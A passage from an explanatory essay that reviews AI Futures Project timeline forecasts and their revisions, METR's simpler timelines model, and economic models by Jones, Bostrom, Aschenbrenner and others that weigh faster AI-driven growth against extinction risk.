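Little of this delay clearly comes from new data. About 0.6 years came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's parameters implied, and even that may be an overestimate, because the comparison left out a strong result for Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% level. The breakdown therefore supports the group's statement that modelling caused "a larger change in our views than the new empirical evidence". But the total delay depends on which version of the old model it is measured from. It is only 3.25 years when measured from the version with equal doublings, which gave September 2028.

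The two years in the second row reflect both the correction for diminishing returns and a coding error in how the old model filled in AI's contribution between 2025 and the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic had meant to interpolate the research multiplier minus 1, which is the part that AI adds. In their example, this rises exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway there it is 0.1 × √75, or 0.87, so research goes 1.87 times as fast as it would without AI. The code instead interpolated the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5, which gives 1.1 × √(8.5 ÷ 1.1), or 3.06, at the halfway point. The error brought the median forward by about nine months.

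titotal had come close to finding the error. With the intended formula, the multiplier can't fall below 1 in any earlier year, so AI would have sped up research by roughly 10% since 2022, well within Jurkovic's range. The formula in the code does fall below 1, which is why the backward run gave such a large speedup. Kokotajlo and Lifland had said in their reply that they hadn't had time to look closely at that part of the critique. A note added to the forecast in December describes the error.

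The new model also gave a slower takeoff. Takeoff here means the period from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the old model, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model, the main source of acceleration is research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. With median parameters and no other improvements, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and a growing supply of chips speeds up takeoff in all of them.

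Lifland thought the model still predicted too slow a takeoff, because it leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. He put the probability of reaching superintelligence within three years after automated coding at 60%, up from the model's 43%.

### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts

The new model's main coding milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. This is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, which must also be much faster and cheaper than people. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though some older forecasts used looser definitions. The table gives median dates for AGI only, from the AI Futures Project log. A dash means the log has no entry.

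| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: probably faster progress than he expected |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 | Lifland: partly time spent with people who expected AI sooner |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 | Lifland: early versions of the April model, and RE-Bench scores |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – | Kokotajlo: mainly the argument behind the second method |
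| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland: the finished April model |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and "downlift" |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | – | Kokotajlo: cites a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than in AI 2027. Lifland: early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Both: the new model, with adjustments |

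In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was 2032. Lifland's medians for the two milestones are about three years apart, but he told AXRP that his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. His distributions for the first milestone's date and for the time between milestones both have long right tails, so adding them moves the median for the later milestone back by more than the median gap.

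The first model led Lifland to move his date from 2035 to 2031, and the corrections and the new model then led him to move it back to 2035. Other evidence also contributed, so we can't tell from the log how much of either change came from modelling. But the model did produce dates he hadn't expected, and he changed his mind in both directions, which is hard to explain if he was only choosing parameters to fit his existing view.

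The model's effect on Kokotajlo is less clear. In December 2025 he felt that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, and that the next few years would look like AI 2027 delayed by a year or two. The model gave later dates, and he wrote that he was "mostly just going with what the model says rather than my intuitions". But his median forecast for AGI had already moved from 2028 to 2030 by November, and at the time he attributed this to a conversation and slow progress. He may have seen early results from the new model, as Lifland had, though the log has no record of this. His statement is good evidence that he let the model override his intuition in December, but weaker evidence that the model caused the whole two-year change.

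### How newspapers reported the change

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar articles. The AI Futures Project complained that several articles confused the most likely year with the median and implied that the group had been confident about 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also attributed the new model's default dates to Kokotajlo, although those dates came from Lifland's parameters, as stated on the website. The group has since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default.

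In the second method, the May 2025 corrections moved Lifland's median by 15 months, to March 2030, while the most likely year went from 2027 to a near tie between 2027 and 2028. A reporter who compared the old most likely year with the new median would have found an apparent delay of about three years. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two years after AI 2027 came out, but he still gave a probability of about 20% to AGI by the end of 2027.

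### METR's simpler model

The date for the Automated Coder depends heavily on whether each doubling of time horizons keeps taking less time than the last. When Kokotajlo assumed equal doubling times instead and kept his other parameters, the date moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent data, the date was 2030. Lifland tried to avoid choosing the acceleration parameter to suit his conclusions. He told AXRP that he first wrote down how much harder he thought it was to get from one task length to another, without seeing what his answers implied for the parameter, and then fitted the curve to them. He also gave some weight to how well the curve matched past data.

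In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR built a smaller model that doesn't use time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* reports that the new model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa objected that changing only the AI Futures Model's parameter for how much time-horizon doublings speed up could move its date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

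In his model, the growth rate of software efficiency *S* is *R* × S^(−β), where *R* is now research output, which depends on both labour and computing power. The higher β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, quadrupling software efficiency halves its growth rate for the same research output. As in Davidson's model, AI takes over a growing share of research tasks. Kwa assumed that this share was between a quarter and a half in January 2026 and would rise along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grew.

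He also assumed that AI never automates quite all research, that time horizons don't accelerate, and that doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. These assumptions all push the date later, but his median for automating 99% of AI research was still 2032. Dates after 2036 required both strongly diminishing returns and slow automation, unless growth in research inputs stalled or people deliberately slowed it down.

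This is a useful but not fully independent check on the structure of the AI Futures Model. It reaches a similar date without that model's most disputed assumption, but Kwa started from the group's model, took some of his parameters from other timelines models, and used projections of computing power that resemble the group's after 2030. An error in those shared inputs would affect both forecasts. Kwa also thought the model probably couldn't be tested on past data, because AI had done very little of the research before 2025.

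### The 2026 updates

About three months after the December forecasts for the Automated Coder, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

New evidence probably explains much of this change. In December Kokotajlo had listed developments that would make his dates earlier, including continued growth in time horizons at the current pace and at least a fourfold rise in AI revenue during 2026. He had also said that private information would probably make them earlier. In an AXRP interview recorded before the April update, Lifland gave the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the growth of Anthropic's revenue from Claude Code as reasons his dates might move earlier. The correction for diminishing returns is still valid, because evidence of faster progress doesn't make the old equation right.

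In August the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and changed how the model estimates the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. The model now uses AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes software engineers at leading AI companies) as well as time horizons. The group gives uplift the most weight because it is easier to guess how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon it would need.

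A simplified version of the uplift method has three parameters. Kokotajlo estimated that AI makes engineers twice as fast today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. Uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The Automated Coder would then arrive in about May 2028.

Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a shorter doubling time of about three and a half months, even after an adjustment for an unusually capable model, and using that figure gives late 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because researchers he respects thought uplift was growing more slowly. If AI makes engineers only 1.2 times as fast today, the top of the range in a METR study, the date moves to about May 2029. METR thought that study's figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were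 less likely to take part. The forecast now uses measurements, but judgement about how far to trust them can still move the date by a year or more.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. But his own guesses were inputs to all three. The forecasters had tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but the group acknowledged that they might still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simplified uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

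The August dates are also not quite comparable with earlier ones, because the group now forecasts what would happen if AI progress went as fast as is technically feasible, whereas it had previously been unclear about whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns. The update also corrected a new error in the December model, which had assumed that AI was not yet speeding up research when it calculated the current rate of progress. This made its later predictions too fast.

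The group also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario and estimated that progress was about 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, earlier than either forecaster's median. Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028 roughly matches the delay of a year or two that he had expected in December, before he deferred to the model.

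## How much extinction risk faster growth is worth: Jones's models

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones tried to calculate how large a chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. He used the methods economists use to value safety rules and medical care, and a journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, followed in 2024. In his simplest model, the acceptable risk ranged from one in three to zero. Most of that range came from two parameters, the yearly risk and how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

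### When to switch off a risky AI

Jones imagines an AI that raises economic growth to *g* a year and carries a hazard rate of extinction, δ, for as long as it runs. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run it. Consumption per person rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT). To keep the calculation simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that, if humanity survives, consumption then stays constant forever.

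Let u(c) be the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from a year of consuming *c*, with zero for being dead. Society should choose *T* to make this as large as possible:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

One more year of running the AI costs δ × u(c), because everyone might die. It gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. Society should stop when the cost equals the gain, which happens when

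u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

The left side, v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate cancel because they scale the cost and the gain equally.

American regulators value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average annual consumption of $40,000, so v(c) is 6 today. Jones set *g* at 10%, five times the American growth rate of the past 150 years, and δ at 1%, a figure he called "completely made up". The ratio g/δ is then 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today.

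How long that takes depends on relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

With today's consumption set to 1, logarithmic utility is 6 + ln c, and so is v(c). It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, after consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10% a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so in this model society should accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

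With γ at 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and v(c) is 7c − 1. v(c) reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk of extinction.

| γ | Utility | Consumption at the end | Years of running the AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 − 2/√c | 2.25 | 8 | 8% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

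Jones didn't report the row for 1.5. It applies his formula to a value that, according to one reader of the paper, is close to estimates based on people's measured choices.

The yearly risk matters just as much. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, and a year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. If δ is 1.5%, society should run it for less than seven years instead of 40. Nobody can currently tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%, so the simple model doesn't settle whether to run such an AI.

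The same formula shows why people who agree about the risk might still disagree about AI. With γ at 2, a person who consumes half the average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption. At a yearly risk of 2%, that person should want the AI to run for more than five years, while the average person should want it switched off. Jones also worried about differences in γ. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, published by Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), he said that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

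### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI permanently, and adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without guessing the actual risk, Jones calculated the largest risk worth taking, which readers can compare with their own estimate. Without AI, growth is 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. AI raises growth to 10% or, in the extreme case, makes consumption infinite immediately. It may also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years.

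When γ is 2, a person's utility each year is 7 minus 1/c, where c is consumption. Welfare is the total future utility of everyone alive, with less weight on later years. Without AI, the weight falls by 2% a year, 1% because people die and 1% because of discounting, after an allowance for births. The constant 7 is therefore worth 7/0.02, or 350. The 1/c term starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% a year as consumption grows, so its weighted value falls by 4% a year and adds up to 1/0.04, or 25. Welfare without AI is 350 minus 25, or 325, and the largest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of 325 to welfare with AI.

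| Future | Calculation | Welfare | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 | 325 | – |
| 10% growth | 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 | 342 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 7/0.02 | 350 | 7.1% |
| 10% growth, half the deaths | 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 | 458 | 29.0% |
| Infinite consumption, half the deaths | 7/0.015 | 467 | 30.4% |

Infinite consumption adds so little because utility is 6 units a year today and can never exceed 7. Each extra year of life adds another 6 or 7 units, so the gain from longer lives has no such limit.

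For the same reason, γ matters much less once AI lengthens lives. With 10% growth and no change in the death rate, the acceptable risk falls from 35% when γ is just above 1 to 1.9% when γ is 3. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk falls only from 57% to 26.5%. Halving the death rate lowers the yearly fall in weight from 2% to 1.5%, which makes any constant stream of utility a third more valuable. That alone justifies a risk of 25%, even for someone who gains nothing from more consumption. Markus’ Academy, the Princeton webinar series where Jones presented the paper in May 2023, summed this up as trading "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption.

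The results are now sensitive to the discount rate. Jones lowered it so that the distant future counted for more, and considered infinite consumption with γ at 2. If AI didn't change the death rate, the acceptable risk fell from 7% to 3%, because more of value was at stake. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%. Part of that rise comes from holding the birth rate fixed, because fewer deaths then make the population grow faster forever. Jones argued that this was unimportant and gave an example in which the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long. Without any discounting, the acceptable risk in that example is 50%, which is still very high, but the drop from 91% suggests that population growth matters a good deal.

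### What surprised Jones

According to SIEPR, Jones did his first calculations out of curiosity, and the results surprised him. He named two surprises: people with logarithmic utility would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in return for a 50-fold rise in consumption, and halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more.

Jones's surprise implies that he expected something else, but he doesn't say what risk he would have accepted beforehand or would accept now. He cautioned that his results are not predictions or recommendations. He also used his own judgement to reject the model's result that, when γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. He found this "unappealing" and noted that much of the economics literature uses higher values of γ. So the model changed what he expected to follow from standard assumptions,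 but he relied partly on his values to decide which assumptions to keep.

Damon Binder had reported a similar reaction two years earlier. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching a superintelligent system against the risk of other catastrophes while humanity waits. Binder "was surprised by how easily" a risk of a few per cent could be rational to take, though he called any such estimate very speculative.

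### Readers' changes to the model

The pseudonymous blogger harsimony liked Jones's approach but doubted that an AI able to double lifespans and deliver infinite growth would leave the birth rate unchanged. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024) lets AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year, which raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 52%. In this version, the acceptable risk rises linearly with population growth, so fast enough growth would justify a risk of more than 100%, which is meaningless. A society that applied such a rule repeatedly would probably soon destroy itself, since it would have only a 5% chance of surviving four gambles at 52%.

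harsimony then made extra people count for less as the population grows, which lowered the acceptable risk to 36% with a logarithmic formula and 8% with a steeper one. The 36% isn't reliable. For convenience, harsimony set today's population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, which is also the value of extinction. Today's population therefore counts for nothing. The 8% comes from a version that uses the real population, which is so large that further growth barely matters. What remains is mostly the gain from infinite consumption, for which Jones had found a similar figure of 7%.

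In Jones's simple model, switching off the AI ends all growth, which makes running it look better than it should. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) instead allowed ordinary growth of 2% a year after the AI is switched off, and spread the risk over the years in which it runs. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15. The change was mostly small when growth from AI was faster or γ was higher.

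Houlden also let society pause before switching on the AI, so that safety research could lower the yearly risk. A six-month pause that cut the risk by 5 or 10% usually reduced welfare slightly, because it delayed the gains from growth. It raised welfare by as much as 3.3% when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the safety gains were large. When society could choose the length of the pause, the best pause sometimes lasted years. If the risk falls by about 10% a year, a 13-year pause cuts it from 1% to 0.27%. Houlden first reported that pausing was worthwhile only if safety research progressed fast and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he announced that the code behind those results had sometimes stopped at a local optimum instead of the best one, and that the corrected code found worthwhile pauses in other cases.

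These changes answer one common objection to Jones, that he assumes the risk instead of explaining it. His δ is a fixed number that developers can't change. Jones acknowledged that investing in safety might lower the risk, and that waiting might then be best. He replied that at some point no further reduction may be possible, and the calculation then applies. That reply is reasonable for a final decision about a finished system, but it doesn't help with earlier decisions, such as how fast to develop AI, if the speed of progress changes the risk.

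The utility function is harder to defend, because all the evidence about it comes from people at today's levels of consumption or below. Logarithmic utility and γ = 2 are both consistent with a year of life being worth six years of consumption today. After 55-fold growth, a year of life would be worth ten years of consumption under logarithmic utility and about 380 under γ = 2. Houlden also relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that the ceiling on utility may rise as people invent new things, since someone with unlimited wealth today can buy medicines and devices that nobody could have bought a thousand years ago. If so, Jones's second model undervalues growth. The best reply is that longer lives, if AI can provide them, justify an extinction risk of about 25% whatever the value of γ. But that reply depends on how much AI would lengthen life and how much weight the future deserves,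 which are also uncertain.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop advanced AI. He wrote that the question in the title at first struck him as "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics". He found a way to approach it by considering the pandemic, when Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk.

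If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. This is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, it comes to nearly 6% of GDP a year. The calculation gives no weight to future generations, so it should appeal even to people who care only about those alive now.

Willingness to pay for safety is an upper limit on the budget, because the money might not buy much safety. Jones had no data on how much risk spending would remove and used round numbers. In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years.

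| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5% |
| Future people equal in number to today's also count | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the best share, as the fifth row shows, because less money then does most of the job.

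Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges. The average share was 8.1%. In 65% of the simulations it was at least 1%, and in 33% it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In January 2026 he told Dave Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that the numbers were "really shockingly large". He couldn't give an exact figure but said the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

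The baseline figure looks too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of income. By his figures, the spending removes two thirds of the removable risk, which lowers each person's chance of being killed by a third of a percentage point. He values the life that an average American will have left in ten years at about 120 years of today's income, so this reduction in risk is worth about 0.4 years of income, a quarter of the cost.

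The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The equation uses ten years of spending to calculate the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost. Counting all ten years of lost consumption has the same effect on the equation as dividing the risk by ten. If so, 15.8% is the right answer for an extinction risk of 10%, while for a risk of 1% the best amount to spend is nothing. Spending would be worthwhile only for risks above about 2.4%. The simulated averages would be too high for the same reason. In the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the cases he considered.

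The corrected equation still supports heavy spending, but only if the risk is larger or we give some weight to future people. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. At a 5% risk, the equation gives spending of 8.3% of GDP. At a 1% risk, it gives nearly 5% if we count as many future people as are alive today. It does not support Jones's claim that a purely selfish person who puts the risk at 1% should want to spend so much. That claim mattered to his argument because he told Gilson that nobody needs to believe in a high probability of doom to support spending on this scale.

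Jones's 2025 paper comes closest of his work to reporting a changed conclusion. He had thought that standard economics couldn't usefully address how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk, and he came to think that society is very likely spending too little. But he gives no earlier view about the right amount, so we know only that he got an answer from a model when he hadn't expected to.

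### Weighing extinction against deaths from ageing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pushed the argument about longer lives much further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could cure ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for another 1,400 years or so. If *p* is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy when

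(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Most of the gap between this 97% and Jones's 25 to 30% comes from different assumptions about how far AI extends life and how much distant years count. Jones doubles life expectancy and discounts the future, while Bostrom's first model multiplies remaining life by 35 and counts a year of life in the year 3000 as much as one now. At the 3% discount rate Bostrom uses in later versions, the 97% falls to 44%.

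A choice between launching now and never launching is too crude, so Bostrom added the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. In his basic timing model, people should wait as long as another year of research saves more expected life than the year's ordinary deaths cost. Let *r* be the rate at which research lowers the risk, m₀ the death rate now (1 in 40) and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). Waiting another year raises the chance of a successful launch by r × p. Against this, people have a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, which costs them something only if the launch would have succeeded. Allowing also for the year of life they get while waiting, the best moment comes when

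p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 4 years |

The longest waits are justified when safety research progresses at an intermediate pace. Very slow progress favours an immediate launch, because waiting achieves little while people keep dying, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

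Bostrom then added discounting, a better quality of life after a successful launch, and a preference for gaining the next ten years over ten years in the distant future. He also argued that safety research should progress fastest just after the finished system exists, since researchers can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He also listed many ways a real pause could go wrong, such as coming too early or driving the work into secret military programmes. He drew no policy recommendation from the models.

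In 2003 Bostrom showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction and all possible future people count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, his new paper, counts only existing people, so it addresses a different question and doesn't show that he changed his mind. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he said he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people as his all-things-considered view, though it might be one part of a more plausible view. In his preface to the LessWrong version, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers.

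### What Bostrom's critics dispute

Several readers in the LessWrong discussion answered that leaving out future people makes the calculation unnecessary, because if only people alive today count, and only AI can save them from ageing, they should gamble almost everything on AI. One critic added that existing people do care whether humanity continues, so a model of their interests should include that. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future ones, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully share. The critic agreed that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but pointed out that this is far from being indifferent to extinction.

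The critic's point can greatly reduce the acceptable risk. Suppose someone discounts the future at 3% and values humanity's survival ten times as much as their own remaining life. The largest risk worth taking for the cure for ageing then falls from 44% to about 7%. Without discounting, it falls only from 97% to 76%, because 1,400 years of life count for so much. Jones's models count future generations but share part of the problem. Jones notes that they treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, whereas many people think extinction is worse.

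Other commenters objected that AI might lead to outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful owners dominating everyone else forever. Bostrom's models don't include such an outcome, and adding one with a negative value would lower the acceptable risk. One reader doubted that the powerful would have any use for servants once machines did all the work better. Another replied that people also seek dominance for its own sake.

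There may also be safer ways to live longer. A commenter complained that Bostrom modelled safety research in detail but covered medical progress without superintelligence in only a couple of side calculations. Bostrom agreed that better anti-ageing medicine would justify a longer wait, but said that progress so far had been slow. His paper shows that if medicine were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, people could wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten years.

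In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objected that nobody had asked the people whose lives Bostrom was weighing. He expects that most people, if offered a thousand years of life in return for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, would find the offer absurd. He thinks building superintelligence should require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticised Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

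Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. By his formula, if safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, a person with 8 years left should want a launch once the risk is down to 54%, while a person with 60 years left should want to wait until it is down to 13%.

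## Whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk

In Bostrom's formula, waiting is beneficial because safety research continues in the meantime. But waiting also prolongs exposure to existing dangers, such as nuclear arsenals.

The total risk of extinction depends on the accumulated hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over all the years in which people face it. If the accumulated hazard is *X*, the chance of survival is e^(−X). The speed of technological progress can change both how high the hazard rate is and how many years it lasts. Many people who worry about extinction assume that slower progress is safer, because the inventions that most threaten humanity are recent, and a slower pace should delay the next ones and leave more time to prepare. But slower progress lowers the total risk only if it reduces the accumulated hazard.

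### One journey at several speeds

Suppose technology has two dangerous stages ahead, each lasting 50 years at today's pace. The hazard rate is 0.1% a year in the first stage and 0.4% in the second, and after that humanity is permanently safe. The accumulated hazard is 50 × 0.001 + 50 × 0.004, or 0.25, which gives a 78% chance of survival. If technology moves twice as fast, people spend half as long in each stage, so the accumulated hazard halves to 0.125 and the chance of survival rises to 88%.

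This assumes that the danger comes from being at a certain level of technology, as with missiles that someone might fire in any year. The forum reference entry *State vs. step risk* calls this a state risk. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new level, as with the first run of an untried experiment. The entry credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Suppose instead that the inventions of the first stage carry a total hazard of 0.05 and those of the second 0.20, however quickly people make them. The sum is still 0.25, but it no longer depends on speed.

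Moving faster might also make each step more dangerous. If the hazard rate rises with the square of the speed, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard rate but halves the time exposed to it, so the accumulated hazard doubles to 0.5.

| Pace | Survival if risk depends on the level | Survival if each step has a fixed risk | Survival if the hazard rate rises with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
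| Today's | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Twice as fast | 88% | 78% | 61% |
| Half as fast | 61% | 78% | 88% |
| Today's for 50 years, then a permanent stop | falls towards 0% | 95% | 95% |

If the hazard rate is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ, going *m* times as fast multiplies the accumulated hazard by m^(ζ−1). The three columns set ζ to 0, 1 and 2. Going faster lowers the accumulated hazard when ζ is below 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1.

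If each step of technological progress carries a fixed risk, slowing down doesn't reduce total risk, but stopping avoids the risk from every later step. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, place Jones's models in this fixed-risk category, which is why his rule concerns when to stop and not how fast to go. If risk instead depends on the level of technology, stopping leaves people exposed to the same hazard rate forever. At 0.1% a year, their chance of surviving a thousand years is 37%, and their chance of surviving ten thousand is less than 1 in 20,000.

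### Why risk might rise and then fall

The example simply assumes that the danger ends. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, tried to explain why it might, in a model he drafted as a summer research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, divides the economy into a sector that makes consumption goods and a sector that makes safety, which covers anything from secure laboratories to arms treaties. If total consumption is *C* and total safety output is *H*, the hazard rate is proportional to

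C^ε × H^(−β)

where ε measures how strongly consumption raises risk and β how strongly safety lowers it. Aschenbrenner's illustration sets ε to 0.4 and β to 0.3. Doubling both sectors then multiplies the hazard rate by 2^0.1, so it rises by about 7%. An economy that always devotes the same share of its work to safety therefore becomes more dangerous as it grows.

In the model, risk falls only if people shift from producing consumption goods to producing safety, which they do as they get richer. When relative risk aversion, γ, is above 1, they come to value a longer life more than extra consumption, as in Jones's models. This result doesn't require them to care about distant generations. The hazard rate rises while people are poor and neglect safety, then falls once they are rich enough to pay for it. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution.

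| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| ε below β | Risk falls as the economy grows, even if safety's share of the work never rises |
| ε moderately above β, γ above 1 | Risk rises, then falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting |
| ε moderately above β, γ at or below 1 | People move into safety too slowly, and catastrophe is certain in the end |
| ε far above β | Risk grows even if nearly everyone works on safety, and catastrophe is certain |

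In this model, long-run growth in income per person depends on population growth. Catastrophe is certain when ε is "far above" β, meaning that (ε − β)/β is at least as large as the percentage by which income per person eventually grows for each 1% of population growth. Aschenbrenner cites estimates of one half to 2 for that percentage. In his illustration the ratio is one third, so survival is possible. If ε were 0.45 instead of 0.4, the ratio would be one half, and catastrophe would be certain at the low end of the estimates. Nobody has measured ε or β nearly that accurately.

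Aschenbrenner wrote that inevitable catastrophe looked "surprisingly possible". He set this case aside, partly because no action could change the outcome. That is a sensible way to choose between actions, but it means the argument for faster growth applies only if humanity can survive.

In his simulation the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today, a figure other economists often use, and the long-run chance of survival is 19.3%. He then doubled population growth from 1% to 2% a year for thirty years. The hazard rate was higher for centuries afterwards, but it peaked earlier and the chance of survival rose to 20.8%. He noted that an observer hundreds of years later would still conclude that faster growth had increased the risk, which makes the prediction almost impossible to test.

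Growth helps only if it makes people permanently richer. Aschenbrenner simulated forty years of 2% population growth followed by forty years of none. The boom briefly raised the hazard rate, left no lasting wealth to pay for safety, and lowered the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points. Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020), the working paper that followed the draft, kept the inverted U as its main result.

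### What changed in the later versions

Philip Trammell, an economist who had supervised the project, became a co-author, and the 2024 version is a simpler model. It no longer depends on population growth. Technology *A* is the most that people could consume, and they choose what share *x* of it to consume. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products. The hazard rate is proportional to

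A^α × x^β

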